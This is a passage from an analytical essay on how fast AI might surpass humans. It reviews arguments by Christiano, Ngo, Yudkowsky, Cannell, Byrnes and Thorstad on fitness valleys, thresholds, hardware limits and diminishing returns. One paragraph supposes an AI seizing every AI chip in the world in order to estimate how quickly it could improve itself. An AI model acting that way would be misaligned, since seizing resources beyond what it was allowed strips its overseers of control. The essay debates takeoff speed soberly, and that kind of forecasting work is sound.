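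Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Human intelligence also benefits the group far more than the individual who passes on knowledge, and selection acts mostly on individuals. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise steadily.

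In this account, evolution did not have to cross a fitness valley. Apes could have lived for millions of years beside a gentle slope towards technology while selection pushed them in another direction. If so, the time evolution took to produce us is a poor measure of how difficult that was.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo tests the argument by asking why no other animal has anything like human culture. He gives three possible reasons, with a rough probability that each matters most: culture may be of little use to a species without our other mental skills (40%), selection may not favour it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). Only the second fits Christiano's account well. One point in its favour is that the first animal with a gift for speech gains little if no others understand it. But relatives who share the gene could understand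 it, and other kinds of cooperation seem to have started among kin.

Ngo's stronger reply is that developers overlook things too, as most did with neural networks after an influential critique in 1969. He puts the chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems at only 30%. A commenter answered that Christiano's argument doesn't require clever developers, because even clumsy ones who judge every system by its usefulness are selecting for usefulness, which evolution never did. That seems right, but progress under clumsy selection can still stall and then jump when someone finds the missing idea.

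### Thresholds that can be crossed only once

Yudkowsky discusses in detail an objection to his own view, which is that humans may have outdone chimpanzees by crossing a threshold that no machine can cross again. According to this objection, people landed on the Moon largely because there are billions of us and we can pass on knowledge, and only partly because each of us has a better brain. Once a species can accumulate knowledge, a better brain would bring no comparable gain.

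Yudkowsky answers that we may be barely over the threshold. Machines could copy a complete skill between them, or make thousands of copies of their best scientist, whereas people spend years teaching each other imperfectly. The objector can reply that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing. Yudkowsky then points to the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, although speech came first.

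A simple model of copying, which Ngo takes from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, favours Yudkowsky here. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the last, the first failure comes on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99.9% at the thousandth. On this measure the benefit of better copying never levels off. But books already preserve text almost perfectly, so AGI's advantage from better copying would lie mainly in skills that people find hard to write down.

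The other proposed threshold is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no superintelligence is possible. This resembles the computer science result that one simple computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a person who could never understand linear algebra might still, with endless paper and patience, work through every step of a program that does. An immortal mouse might manage this too, but neither would be any closer to understanding linear algebra.

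This is a good reply to Egan's fictional theorem, but it doesn't tell us how much a more general mind would gain. Yudkowsky admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time threshold. He also concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology anyone has imagined. This supports the objector only weakly, because people are more likely to imagine technologies they can grasp.

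### An efficient brain and a well-searched design space

Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a takeoff lasting days or weeks ("foom") is unlikely, because an AI would have to improve its hardware or software by several orders of magnitude quickly. He thinks the brain is near the best trade-off available to conventional hardware, a claim his critics dispute, and that new chip factories take far too long to build. On software, he notes that hundreds of millions of years of variation and selection produced similar neural circuits in distant lineages, and that AI researchers then rediscovered them. He infers that there is probably no vastly better approach within easy reach.

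He calculates the hardware limit from estimates he made in 2023. He estimated that the world had under a million top AI chips, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day, and that training a human-level system would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. If each further level takes ten times as many, an AI that seized every chip would need more than a week to get one level beyond humans on the higher training estimate. On the lower one, it might get three levels beyond in about the same time. The stock of chips has grown enormously since 2023, which loosens the limit.

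Wentworth disputes the step from brain efficiency to conclusions about takeoff. A brain can be as efficient as its circumstances allow and still perform far worse than a machine in other circumstances, if even one constraint severely limits brains but barely affects machines. Cannell could answer that he was asking what an AI might gain within days, and that power stations, like chips, take years to build.

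The argument from repeated solutions is weaker than it looks, because those lineages all started from the same kind of neuron and may never have reached a design on the far side of a wide fitness valley.

### One core idea or twenty

Steven Byrnes (2025) reaches nearly the opposite view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has yet found and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million similar units and seems to learn vision, language and reasoning in much the same way. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain.

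From this he estimates that a system of this kind could learn to human level on a single gaming graphics chip. He also thinks it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the point where it first looked impressive to full superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a forecast, allows for millions of person-years over a similar gap. Beyond the human level he sees easy gains in size, speed, motivation and copying, nearly all of which evolution missed because of bodily constraints or because its goals were different. His argument doesn't depend on a better design on the far side of a fitness valley, since he thinks the brain's own algorithm would be enough.

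A commenter objected that a simple core could still consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. The genome has plenty of room for 20. Because the brain evolved by local search, each innovation was probably useful by itself. Progress in AI would then be gradual, since an AI with only some of the innovations should work to some extent, perhaps as a very expensive AGI or one no better than an unskilled worker.

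That objection relies on step 1 of the inference about intelligence, that selection mainly keeps what helps immediately. The limit that seems to leave room for intelligence above the human level also suggests that a mind can be built from pieces that are each useful on their own. Byrnes answers that a machine missing some of the pieces would not look impressive, so by the time anyone noticed it, the work would be nearly done. He has a point, because each innovation had to be useful only to an animal. A learning rule that helps a fish find food might be worth nothing to an employer, so a series of small gains for animals could look like one sudden gain to investors.

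### Diminishing returns

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow quickly for long, partly because ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014, but by one estimate each unit of research effort achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Better hardware also improves performance less than one might expect. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

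One serious reply from economists is that if AI systems can do research, and money can buy more of them, the number of researchers grows along with the economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) show that growth can then accelerate even though each new idea takes more work than the last. Thorstad answers that diminishing returns are one of several reasons for doubt, and that he never called them decisive. He thinks believers in an intelligence explosion have not given an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons.

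The disagreement is about the size of a number, *k*, that Yudkowsky borrows from nuclear physics. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible *k* times as much improvement in the next. If *k* is 0.5, all the rounds together add up to twice the first, and if *k* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. If *k* is 1 or more, improvement continues until something else stops it. In the first nuclear reactor, *k* was only 1.0006, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes. Nobody knows *k* for AI research, and it may change from one round to the next.

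### Distance, advantage and speed

Many of these writers talk past each other because "how far AI might exceed us" can refer to three different quantities. Headroom is the distance from human to optimal intelligence. Practical advantage is what a mind could do in the world by covering that distance. Speed is how quickly AI covers it.

The distance between human and optimal ability does not determine how much advantage an AI would gain by crossing it. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. But a trader who is right just 51% of the time has about a 98% chance of coming out ahead after 10,000 even bets. The speed of improvement can vary independently of both distance and advantage, since an AI could approach a distant optimum over a century or a nearby one in a week.

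Fitness valleys could have kept evolution from reaching better brain designs, so evidence about them bears on how far AGI might exceed humans. However, it bears on only one of the four sources of headroom, and that source is smaller if Wentworth is right. If biologists proved that animals easily cross wide valleys, the estimate of how much better a brain could learn from the same experience should fall, but the estimate of how much faster a machine could run should not change.

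Whether evolution can cross fitness valleys matters less for AGI's practical advantage over humans, which also depends on the task, how long experiments take and how many copies of a mind are running. Even people who already had the best possible learning algorithm would struggle to compete with a million fast copies of themselves.

Whether evolution can cross fitness valleys is close to irrelevant to how fast AI will progress. Christiano, Cannell, Byrnes and Thorstad disagree mainly about that speed, and their arguments depend on what developers select for, how much computing power they have and how many ideas are still missing. None of these can be inferred from how often mutations rescued a lineage of less fit animals. Valleys among the designs that AI developers search through would matter, because progress could stall for years and then jump, but biologists can't tell us whether those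 valleys exist by studying genomes.
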